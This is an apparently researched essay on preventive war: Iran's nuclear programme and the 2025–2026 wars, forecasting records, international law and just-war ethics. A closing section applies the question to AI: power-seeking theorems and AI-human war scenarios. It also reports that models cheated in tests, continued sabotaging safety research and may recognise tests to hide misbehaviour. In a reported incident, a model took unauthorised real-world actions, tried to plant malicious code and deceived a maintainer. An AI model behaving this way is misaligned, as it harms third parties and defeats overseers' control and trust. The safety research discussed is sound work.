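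Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. The visit did not happen because Israel began bombing that day. Weiss (2026) reported in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* that no inspector had ever seen the plant and that its exact location remained unconfirmed.

The strikes destroyed or damaged machines that Iran would need to make a weapon quickly. But governments now know less about the material Iran would use, so they are less likely to notice if it decides to make one.

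### The war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Trump justified the war by citing an "imminent threat", and some officials had said beforehand that Iran was weeks away from a nuclear weapon, according to Global News. CIA director John Ratcliffe also called Iran an immediate threat.

Gabbard's written testimony to the Senate on 18 March did not support the claim about a weapon. She wrote that Iran had made no effort since June 2025 to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium (Hall and Schneid, 2026). She left this out when she spoke, and said instead that before the war Iran had been trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Defense One (2026) pointed out the difference. When a senator pressed her, Gabbard said she had not had time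 to read everything aloud and did not disown the written version, according to Arab News' *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds*.

Perhaps Iran was repairing other parts of the programme. Neither version describes a country weeks from a bomb. The missing uranium was still a danger because Iran might have enriched it further in a small hidden plant, but nobody had publicly shown that Iran was doing so.

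The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists damage to the Natanz nuclear site on 2 March and the appointment of Khamenei's son Mojtaba as supreme leader on 3 March. Gabbard told senators that Iran's government appeared intact but badly weakened, and that the country had lost most of its ability to project conventional military power. She expected the government, if it survived, to begin rebuilding its missile and drone forces over several years.

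The nuclear picture changed much less. Attackers struck nuclear sites again in the new war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Raises 'Proliferation' Fears Over Iran Sites* (2026). Yet the IAEA's June reports differed very little from those it issued just before the war, as Al-Monitor (2026) noted, because inspectors still could not see the uranium or the sites.

Iran's new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, may want a nuclear weapon more than his father, Ali Khamenei, did. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported in July that American agencies believed he wanted a warhead small enough for a long-range missile. His father had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Mojtaba has never publicly called for them, and his government reaffirmed that it would not acquire them in a memorandum with the United States,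 which both countries have since broken.

Officials told the Times that much of the intelligence about Mojtaba's views came from before the war, so he may already have wanted a bomb. If so, the attack changed Iran's policy by killing a more hesitant leader and helping to bring Mojtaba to power, rather than by changing Mojtaba's mind.

Heavy fighting wound down in April but resumed at times during the summer. In July Iran killed three Americans in an attack on a base in Jordan, and American officials thought Iran-linked hackers were probably behind cyberattacks on more than 100 US water systems. By September, according to Ynet's *US intelligence*, American agencies thought the war had left Iran more confident that it could do damage across the region.

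### Where Iran stood in December 2026

There was still no settlement in early December. American forces had redirected 163 ships while blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was threatening and attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions. Trump had said that week that the United States no longer needed an agreement, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*. He also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

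Inspections had not resumed at the bombed sites. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

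Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding those sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But in July Ynet cited a Wall Street Journal report that Iran had gathered centrifuges inside a fortified mountain near Natanz. Grossi's agency cannot confirm that the programme is peaceful, because it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material.

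Iran is not known to have built a bomb, so the attacks may have delayed one. They have not removed the enriched uranium, and the delay has not so far led to a lasting agreement or a less hostile government.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions about when rivals would obtain dangerous weapons.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| CIA, July 1949: the first Soviet atomic bomb would probably come in mid-1953 | The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 |
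| US officials, 1950: 200 Soviet bombs by mid-1954 | The Soviet Union had about 150 |
| US intelligence, 1958: the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962 | It had about four ready in 1961 |
| US intelligence, August 1964: China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year | China tested one in October |
| President Kennedy, 1963: 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s | Six or seven had them or had tested a device |
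| Benjamin Netanyahu, 1992: Iran would be able to build a bomb in three to five years | Iran had no known bomb in December 2026 |
| US intelligence, 2002: Iraq would probably have a bomb by 2010 if left unchecked | Iraq had no active programme |

The supposed Soviet lead in the third row, known as the "missile gap", became an issue in the 1960 American presidential election. Satellite photographs showed the next year that the United States was ahead. The estimate of 500 missiles largely reflected what Soviet factories could produce, but Soviet leaders chose to build very few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for better ones.

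Kennedy's prediction failed for a similar reason. Sweden, West Germany, Japan and several other countries could probably have built bombs but decided not to. Some predictions that look like forecasts of capability are therefore partly forecasts of decisions, which makes them less reliable. In March 2026, Gabbard made her forecast explicitly conditional on such a decision when she said that Iran could begin to develop a viable intercontinental missile before 2035 "should Tehran attempt" it.

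A sound forecast may not come true, because people may act on it. Sabotage, sanctions and the 2015 nuclear agreement all slowed Iran's nuclear programme, so Iran might have had a bomb long ago if everyone had ignored Netanyahu's warning. This does not excuse the estimate on Iraq, which was wrong about what existed at the time.

Fears about nuclear use have so far been much too pessimistic. No state has attacked with a nuclear weapon since the United States bombed Japan in 1945, although ten states have held them. Fears that nuclear weapons would lead to other kinds of harm have more support. Pakistan sent troops across the line dividing Kashmir the year after its 1998 nuclear tests, and Russia has used nuclear threats to discourage outside help for Ukraine. Chemical weapons have a worse record than nuclear weapons, since Iraq and Syria both used theirs repeatedly.

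### How much the record can prove

The years that each nuclear-armed state has held its weapons add up to about 500. If every state had the same independent 0.6% chance of using one in any year, there would still be about a 5% probability of seeing no attack in those 500 years. So the record makes a much higher rate unlikely, but it does not rule out 0.6%. With nine nuclear states today, that rate would mean about a 5% chance each year that at least one of them attacks.

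The peaceful years are not really independent, because many belong to the same few rivalries. There are far fewer attacks to learn from. Iraq was the target in 1981, in 2003 and in several wartime attacks on its nuclear facilities, so lessons drawn from these cases may be specific to Saddam's government.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a state had chosen differently. If Israel had spared Osirak, Iraq might have built a bomb with the reactor's plutonium, or inspectors might have kept the reactor peaceful. The Office of Net Assessment study points out that an attack may destroy the evidence that there was ever a threat. Successful attackers can therefore look needlessly aggressive. An attacker who was wrong about the target's plans can also keep claiming to have prevented a disaster.

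Governments also tend to leave alone the rivals that can hit back hard, and these are the rivals whose later conduct we can observe. The Soviet Union may have stayed at peace with the United States because its leaders never wanted a war, or because they knew they would not survive one.

This last uncertainty may not matter much to a government deciding whether to strike. Even if deterrence kept a hostile Soviet Union from attacking, waiting was still the better choice, though that lesson applies to the next rival only if the same threat of retaliation would deter it. The threat is unlikely to deter an attacker who expects to remain unidentified, so the Cold War is a poor guide to weapons that small, unknown groups might one day make.

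## Whether law and ethics allow attack on a forecast

After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the United States joined the rest of the UN Security Council in condemning the raid. American officials said there was no evidence that Iraq had launched an attack or was planning one. They added that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), an article on the legal website Just Security, quotes this statement to criticize the American government that went to war with Iran 45 years later.

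### The Charter and the *Caroline*

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter allows two exceptions: the Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately.

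Lawyers have long disagreed over whether a state must be attacked before it may use force. The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell holds that it must, unless the UN Security Council authorises force, according to the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*. Supporters of this strict reading often cite the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, although the judges expressed no view on imminent attacks because neither side had raised the issue.

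The United States and some other governments accept *anticipatory self-defence*, the use of force against an imminent armed attack. They trace it to an exchange of letters about the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted this test but argued that the raid had met it. Lawyers still use Webster's words, for example in the TRT World Research Centre's *The War on Iran and the Unravelling of Legal Order*.

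Taken literally, "no moment for deliberation" would rule out almost any planned strike, including Israel's in 1967, which its cabinet had debated for days. Most lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence read the phrase less literally but still require an identifiable attack. The government in the five-year case cannot identify one. In 1996 the International Court of Justice also declined to endorse the argument that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat.

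A government with a worrying forecast can ask the Security Council to authorise force. Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, argued that if the Council refuses, there will "by definition" be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment, and for considering force again later (iranians.global reproduces the passage). His argument is usually right about a danger that is years away, but it is wrong if the rival is about to move its weapons where bombs can't reach them. Any permanent member can also veto a request, however good the evidence.

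### The case for a looser test

The US National Security Strategy of 2002 proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat to the capabilities and objectives of today's adversaries". Lawyers had traditionally considered a threat imminent when armies, navies and air forces were visibly preparing to attack. Terrorists and hostile states could hide chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and use them without warning, and a rule that depends on visible warning gives no protection against such an attack.

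The philosopher Jeff McMahan replied in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that the strategy claimed a right to preventive war under the less controversial name of pre-emption. Vice President Dick Cheney came close to admitting this in October 2003. He ridiculed critics who said the threat from Saddam Hussein had not been imminent, but he did not argue that it had been.

Michael Schmitt (2003), in *Preemptive Strategies in International Law*, offered a more careful version. He argued that a state may strike during its last opportunity to defend itself effectively if the opponent is able to attack and has "irrevocably committed itself" to doing so. For example, members of a terrorist group might have agreed to bomb a city next month and be meeting tonight for the last time before they scatter. It would be absurd to wait until the bombers were on their way, because the police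 or army may have no later chance to stop them.

*Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense* (2012), by Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposes factors for judging whether an attack is imminent. They include how soon and how probable the attack is, whether it would continue a pattern of armed activity, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be later chances to stop it with less harm to bystanders. A capability forecast helps in estimating the harm and perhaps in judging the later chances, but it adds little about how probable the attack is or whether it would continue a pattern.

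Because these are factors to weigh, a government could try to make up for thin evidence of an attack by stressing how terrible it would be. Bethlehem limited this by requiring a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an attack is imminent. He was also writing about armed groups, not states. Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* recounts that when the law professor Jack Goldsmith called a similar American test virtually equivalent to the 2002 doctrine, Bethlehem insisted there was a big difference.

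The last-opportunity argument is much weaker when a government uses it to justify destroying a weapon rather than stopping an attack. A state that has lost its last chance to destroy a rival's bomb may still be able to deter its use, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. If losing that chance were enough, the argument would have justified attacking nearly every successful nuclear programme, including France's. It separates dangerous programmes from the rest only if it also requires that the rival be committed to attacking.

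### The legal dispute over Iran

Israel and the United States made several legal claims for their attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. None relied on Iran's capability alone.

Four days after it attacked Iran in June 2025, Israel told the Security Council by letter that it faced an "existential and imminent threat". Adil Haque pointed out in Just Security that the letter did not expressly mention self-defence or Article 51. Schmitt set out the best case for Israel in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Ali Khamenei had said the month before the attack that Israel should and would be "eradicated", and Schmitt thought a country that makes such threats should bear the risk that others will believe them. He was willing to treat a weapon that Iran would probably acquire soon as a present capability, because Iran could assemble one secretly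 and store it underground.

Schmitt admitted that this required a liberal reading of every condition, and he thought lawyers could plausibly argue either side. He most doubted that this was the last opportunity to act, since American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the attack. Intent seems at least as serious a problem. American intelligence had judged that Iran was not building a bomb, and a government that has not decided to build a weapon can hardly have committed itself irrevocably to using one.

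In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, a professor of military law, rejected Israel's claim. He found no open sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack. He also denied that states have acquired a new right to destroy other countries' weapons programmes. The Security Council condemned the Osirak raid, and the muted reaction to the al-Kibar raid did not amount to legal approval.

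Gill accepted that other states sometimes tolerate illegal force in an emergency. His suggested examples were the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's Kosovo campaign in 1999 and perhaps the al-Kibar raid. He thought each case offered almost no chance of a negotiated settlement and involved no more force than the emergency required. He doubted that the bombing of Iran met either condition.

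In Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025), Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany agreed that preventive self-defence is unlawful but defended Israel on other grounds. They argued that Israel and Iran were already fighting, both directly and through armed groups backed by Iran, and that a state already in a conflict may escalate if the danger grows, provided the escalation is necessary and proportionate. On this view, a forecast of an Iranian bomb could affect how hard Israel fought but could not by itself give Israel a right to start a war.

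The American government relied on the same idea in 2026, after first arguing that the Iranian threat was imminent. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was imminent because Israel was about to strike Iran, which would probably respond by attacking American bases (*Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026)). By this reasoning, a state could create its own right of self-defence by having an ally provoke the enemy. In April, the U.S. State Department's legal adviser said in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) that the United States did not rely on imminence. The adviser described the February attack as the latest round of a conflict under way since at least June 2025, and said there was no need to justify each round separately.

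Just Security's reply to this statement is persuasive. President Trump had announced an "Official END" to the June war, and the legal adviser identified no Iranian attack on either country after it. Both of Iran's missile barrages against Israel in 2024 followed Israeli attacks. The legal adviser also confuses the rules for how to fight with the rules for when a state may start fighting. Under the Geneva Conventions, capturing a single soldier may create an armed conflict, so that soldiers on both sides are legally protected from the outset. If such a conflict also removed the need to justify a new attack, Russia could have defended its 2022 invasion of Ukraine by citing the fighting it had begun in 2014.

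The legal adviser returned to the last-opportunity argument in a footnote, saying that the last effective chance to protect civilians from a nuclear attack by a "rogue regime" comes before the regime has a nuclear weapon. Even here, the American case depended on Iran's open hostility, and the legal adviser had earlier listed Iranian attacks and threats at length. These are much better evidence of Iran's aims than its uranium is, though they do not show that Iran meant to start a nuclear war.

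Many specialists were unconvinced that the 2026 attack on Iran was legal. Marko Milanovic called it "manifestly illegal", according to Common Dreams, which also quoted Haque's view that Iran had broken the Charter as well by striking American allies that had taken no part. Shany and Cohen suggested that mild Western reactions showed dissatisfaction with the law and that it should change. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) argued against them that the war clearly violated existing law. Whether the law ought to permit such attacks is partly a moral question.

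### Walzer's threshold and Luban's rule

The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought the *Caroline* test too strict, but he also rejected preventive war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a state may strike first when three conditions hold:

- its enemy shows a manifest intent to injure it;
- the enemy is actively preparing, to a degree that makes this intent a positive danger;
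- waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

Walzer thought Israel met this standard in 1967. A capability forecast can help to establish only the increased risk, because intent and active preparation both concern how a state will use its power. Walzer did not count the build-up of a normal arms race as active preparation. He also gave little weight to leaders' boasts, so he would probably have required more evidence of Iran's intentions than Schmitt did.

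The philosopher David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), asked what would happen if every state were allowed to fight preventive wars. He defended the ban on striking first mainly because it makes war less common. If India may attack Pakistan because Pakistan's strength is growing, Pakistan may attack India for the same reason, and each has more cause to fear the other. Suppose 40 states will acquire some weapon and each has an 11% chance of being hostile, the figure used earlier. A rule that allowed attacks on all of them would permit 40 wars to prevent about four.

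Luban made an exception for threats from rogue states, which he identified by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of violence and a growing capacity to do harm. Only the last of these concerns capability. He excluded from the exception any threat whose seriousness does not come from the target's deliberate actions, which would seem to rule out attacking a neighbour merely because its economy is growing.

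Governments could easily abuse this exception. Shue (2005) regarded Luban's article as largely a defence of the Bush administration's policy. McMahan noted that the administration cited forbidden weapons, recent aggressive war and threatening language in its case against Iraq, and that critics could make the same charges against the United States. A usable exception would need someone other than the attacker to decide which states are rogues.

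### Who is liable to attack

A rule that makes war rare could still permit a government to wrong the people it kills. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan explains that a person is *liable* to attack if they have done something that removes their right not to be attacked, provided that the attack is necessary and proportionate. Someone who tries to murder you is liable to defensive force. Killing a person who is not liable wrongs them, even if it is justified because it prevents a much greater evil. McMahan calls this weaker defence a necessity justification.

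People can become liable before they attack anyone. McMahan imagines someone who is seriously considering a murder, which raises the intended victim's risk of death from almost nothing to 10%. He asks why, if this is the only chance to intervene, an innocent person should bear that risk to spare the person who wrongly created it.

The government in the forecast case also faces a risk of about 10%, but that figure comes from its own uncertainty. Its rival's leaders may never have considered an attack. If they have not, they have not wrongly imposed a risk on anyone, so McMahan's reason for holding the would-be murderer liable does not apply to them.

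Even when leaders are planning a war, most of the people killed in a preventive attack are not the planners. They may be soldiers on their home bases who know nothing of the plan. Traditional just war theory treats soldiers as legitimate targets because they threaten others, but soldiers in peacetime threaten nobody. A theorist who still considers them legitimate targets must therefore find another basis for their liability to attack.

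One possible basis is that the soldiers volunteered for an army they knew their government was likely to misuse. This argument has some force against willing members of an aggressive regime's elite units, but much less against conscripts or soldiers of a state with no record of aggression. The whole objection also matters less for sabotage that kills no one, since damaging a centrifuge does not violate anybody's right to life.

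A necessity justification is still available, but it sets a high standard. Suppose a strike would certainly kill 1,000 people who are not liable and has an even chance of success, and the target has an 11% chance of attacking. The attack would have to kill about 18,000 people for the strike to save as many as it killed, on average. McMahan requires the lives saved to substantially outnumber the dead when the killing is intentional. If that means five to one, the attack would have to kill about 91,000.

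A nuclear attack on a large city could kill that many, so McMahan's view does not rule out every strike. A full war is much harder to justify. If it would kill 100,000 people who are not liable, the attack it is meant to prevent would have to kill about nine million. McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but very rarely in practice.

David Rodin took a stricter view in *The Problem with Prevention* (2007), arguing that self-defence cannot justify preventive war because its targets are not yet engaged in wrongful aggression. He also argued that its results cannot justify it, because nobody can estimate a war's long-term results well enough. That doubt applies to the figures just given, but a government that declines to make any estimate must still decide whether to attack.

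### The duty to protect and the case for review

A defender of preventive war can answer that a government's first duty is to protect its own people, and that it risks their lives if it lets a rival acquire the power to destroy its cities. Citizens might reasonably ask why they should run that risk to respect the rights of foreign soldiers.

McMahan offers a case that supports the defender. In it, you will soon be completely paralysed for a time, and only one hospital can keep you alive. An old enemy tells you he will kill you there, and you find his detailed plans in a diary, but he persuades the police that you are deluded. If you have no other way to survive, it seems permissible to kill him first.

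Without the threat and the diary, you would know only that your enemy will have a key to your room. You could ask for another room or a guard, but surely you could not justifiably kill him. A government's duty to its citizens likewise gives it a strong reason to build defences and find allies, but does not obviously permit it to kill people who have done nothing to threaten those citizens.

The duty carries more weight when the possible harm is enormous and no defence would work. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argued that preventive force can be justified to protect basic human rights, but only under institutions that hold states accountable and don't leave the decision to the attacker. A government that wanted to attack would first have to present its evidence to the Security Council. After the attack, impartial investigators would check its claims,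 and it would face penalties if they were false. If the Council failed to act, a coalition of democratic states might authorise force instead.

Buchanan and Keohane's scheme would discourage false pretexts and careless intelligence. A government that had to let outsiders examine its case for invading Iraq, and then face penalties for its mistakes, might have been more careful. But the most powerful states would have to accept the penalties, which seems unlikely, and investigators could verify a weapon more easily than an intention. John Lango objected that the scheme included just war principles without considering how to formulate them. McMahan made a related criticism in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*. He agreed with most of the political scientist's proposals for new laws and institutions, but wrote that Doyle had largely overlooked an important moral constraint on preventive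 war. A fair procedure for approving an attack cannot by itself make the people targeted liable to it.

### A certain weapon and no plan

Suppose that a state is certain to acquire a nuclear weapon in five years, and that its leaders have formed no plan to use it. The main tests give these results:

| Test | What an attacker would have to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51, strict reading | An armed attack has begun | Not met |
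| *Caroline* | An attack is so close that only force can stop it | Not met |
| Schmitt's last opportunity | Commitment to attack, ability to attack and no later chance to stop it | No commitment |
| Bethlehem | An objective basis for judging an attack imminent | Almost certainly not met |
| Walzer | Intent, active preparation and much greater risk in waiting | No intent or preparation |
| Luban's exception | Militarism, violent ideology, violent record and growing capacity | Depends on the state's past |
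| McMahan on liability | The targets have wrongly raised the risk of an attack | Not met |
| McMahan on necessity | The harm prevented greatly exceeds the harm done, allowing for doubt | Only if the harm is vast |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Evidence good enough for outside reviewers | Depends on their standard |

Luban's exception could permit an attack here because it accepts a state's character in place of a plan to attack. This is reasonable up to a point, since a government that has repeatedly invaded its neighbours may well do so again. But in 2002 American intelligence thought Iraq was unlikely to start an attack with its supposed weapons, even though Iraq had most of the features of a rogue state.

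Obeying the tests that forbid an attack also carries a risk. The leaders might form a plan in the sixth year, when their weapon is safe underground, and a government that obeyed the law would then have missed its only chance to disarm them. Suppose that 90% of states in the same position have gone on to use such a weapon against a neighbour. The present leaders have still planned nothing, so they and their soldiers are not liable, but a massacre is very likely if the government waits.

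In this case, it is hard to believe that the government must always hold back. With the same strike and the same five-to-one standard, the necessity justification would require the threatened attack to kill about 11,000 people, not 91,000. Rodin could reasonably ask how anyone arrived at the 90% figure. It cannot be derived from a forecast that the state will have the weapon. The government would need evidence of how similar states have behaved, or of what this one wants.

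## Whether an AI system's capability predicts its aims

A new AI system may have no past conduct to study. It might not exist yet, and its developer can train it quite differently from the previous model. People who worry about such systems therefore often argue from capability that a machine able to outwit everyone would be dangerous whatever its makers intended. Two ideas from the philosophy of AI lead to conflicting conclusions about whether that inference works.

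### Any goal at any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He called this the *orthogonality thesis*. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. Two systems could have the same high level of skill, yet one might want only to make paperclips and the other to cure malaria.

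The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect a very intelligent machine to be wise, kind or cruel. It partly supports the argument that capability reveals little about hostile use, but it concerns which goals are possible, not which are likely. A billionaire could want nothing except stamps, but we can't infer from that what billionaires usually want. To conclude that an AI system's capability doesn't predict its aims, we would also need to know that the training that makes systems capable doesn't tend to give them particular goals.

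Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) that the usual case for fearing AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if intelligence is skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. But a machine that could outdo people at everything would presumably also be able to ask whether its goals were worth pursuing. That seems right, though the machine might ask and still keep the same goals, just as a person can understand the argument for giving up meat and go on eating it.

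### Why different goals could lead to the same conduct

A system whose goal is to make paperclips will make fewer if someone switches it off, and a system whose goal is to cure malaria will cure fewer people. Both would also achieve more with extra money and computers. Steve Omohundro made this point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom named it *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that we should expect many intelligent agents to pursue them. Bostrom's list of these aims includes survival, keeping one's present goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

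If this is right, an AI system's capability is evidence about how it will behave. A stronger system is more likely than a weak one to realise that avoiding shutdown would help it, and to be able to avoid it. The reasoning resembles that of the commitment problem, in which a state that grows stronger can be expected to demand more, whoever governs it.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to express instrumental convergence mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves between states. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is the plan that collects the most reward over time.

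Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or stay on and enter one of three rooms, where it then remains. There are four possible outcomes, and 24 ways to rank them from best to worst. Being off comes first in 6 of those rankings, and one of the rooms comes first in the other 18. So if we know nothing about the robot's goal and treat all the rankings as equally likely, there is a 75% chance that staying on is the better choice.

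Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a given position as roughly the best reward it could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the reward for each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the robot can expect 0.5 from being off and 0.75 from the best of the three rooms. Staying on gives it more power in this sense, even though no single room is better on average than being off.

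The theorems do not assume that every ranking is equally likely. If the numbers in any reward function are shuffled among the outcomes in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour the choice that keeps more options open as will favour the other. This holds when the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one and the agent cares enough about the distant future. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being eaten by a ghost straight away. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) later extended the result to many decision-makers that do not act optimally.

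A more capable robot could reach more rooms. If it could reach 99 instead of three, being off would come first in only 1% of rankings, and staying on would be the better choice in all the others. This is the clearest reason to think that capability could predict at least one kind of unwelcome behavior, resistance to being switched off.

### How strong is the tendency?

The theorems rely on counting possible goals, but developers do not choose goals at random. Suppose training makes each ranking that puts "off" first 27 times as likely as each of the others. In the three-room case, the odds then change from 3 to 1 in favour of staying on to 9 to 1 in favour of switching off. Nobody knows how to aim training that precisely, but the example shows how much the conclusion depends on which goals training tends to produce, which the theorems do not cover.

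Trained systems also may not pursue reward at all. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Turner argued that reward during training strengthens whatever habits of computation led to it, and that the resulting system need not have reward as its goal. A system with a loose collection of such habits might never calculate which choice keeps the most options open.

A system can also keep its options open without harming anyone. Suppose five of the 99 rooms belong to people who want the robot kept out. The robot would stay on for 99% of rankings but trespass for only 5%. It becomes dangerous to people more generally if the best way to reach whichever room it prefers is to seize the building first. Whether AI systems in the real world would have a similar incentive depends on how well people can defend themselves and what they offer a system that cooperates.

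The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) tested Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow imagined a superintelligent system with randomly selected desires and asked which choices rationality would favour. He found three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** A system offered A, B or a coin toss between them never has reason to prefer the toss to both, because its value is the average of the two.
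- **Keeping its present desires,** as Bostrom expected.
- **Having more choices later,** as in the robot example.

He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

If a system chooses among a million plans, a plan that a bias makes ten times likelier than average still has a probability of only about 1 in 100,000. The bias against leaving things to chance may also discourage a system from fighting people, because fighting is among the least predictable things it could do. But thousands of plans could begin with the same step, such as avoiding shutdown, and their small probabilities add up. Gallow's result is therefore a stronger objection to predicting a specific attack than to predicting that a capable system will resist control.

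### Whether people and AI systems could strike a bargain

An AI system whose goals conflict with ours might still prefer a deal to a war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems that have such goals, roughly human-level power and the ability to reason about strategy. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with us.

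Goldstein thinks war between AI systems and people would be relatively likely, partly because the two sides could easily disagree about who would win. Suppose they dispute resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If both think the AI side has a 40% chance of winning, it can expect 30 from war and people can expect 50, so both would do better with any deal that gives the AI side between 30 and 50. But if the AI side puts its chance at 60% while people put it at 35%, the AI side will want at least 50 and people will want at least 55, which adds up to more than the 100 available. Errors of this size are plausible because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before.

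Growing AI capabilities would also create a commitment problem, because they would soon make any bargain out of date. Goldstein adds that the two sides might struggle to limit a war once it had begun. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or civilians, but an AI side may have neither for humans to spare in return.

Goldstein considers the objection that AI systems have no government to lead them in a war. He answers that most wars today are civil wars, which need much less organisation than wars between states. His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions.

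Capability forecasts matter to Goldstein's argument because sudden growth in capability creates the conditions in which bargains fail. But he includes conflicting goals in his definition of the systems he discusses. He supports that assumption by citing instrumental convergence and the difficulty of training a system to have the goals its developers intend. If a particular system does not have conflicting goals, there is nothing to bargain over.

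### Tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do

Developers can at least test existing models, whereas a government can't test a foreign leader. In a *capability test*, testers try to get a model to do something to find out whether it can, while a *propensity test* measures what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

A capability test proves that a model can do at least what it did in the test, but not that it is unable to do more (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*). In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain kind. When other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

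Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that such tests can reliably forecast what future models will do. Testers hope to see an early, harmless version of a dangerous ability before the dangerous version appears, but both might appear at once. Even an AI system's capabilities, then, can be harder to predict than a smooth trend suggests.

Propensity tests, which can give a model an apparent chance to do harm unobserved, have a worse problem. Testers learn something if the model does harm, but a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. The AI Security Institute warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

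Suppose that 10% of models would misbehave in real use, and that well-behaved models always pass the test. If 40% of the bad models also pass, a pass lowers the probability that a model is bad from 10% to about 4%. If 90% of them pass because they recognise the test, the probability falls only to about 9%. Recognising tests is a capability, so good behaviour in a test may become weaker evidence as models improve.

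### Does harmful conduct rise with capability?

So far, whether a model's capability predicts its aims seems to depend on the type of conduct and on how developers trained the model. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat in the institute's hacking exercises, but there was no clear trend with capability. AISI infers that training methods matter a great deal. In separate tests of whether models would undermine safety research, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the company's Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 did not appear to do so.

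A more serious case came in July 2026, when AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

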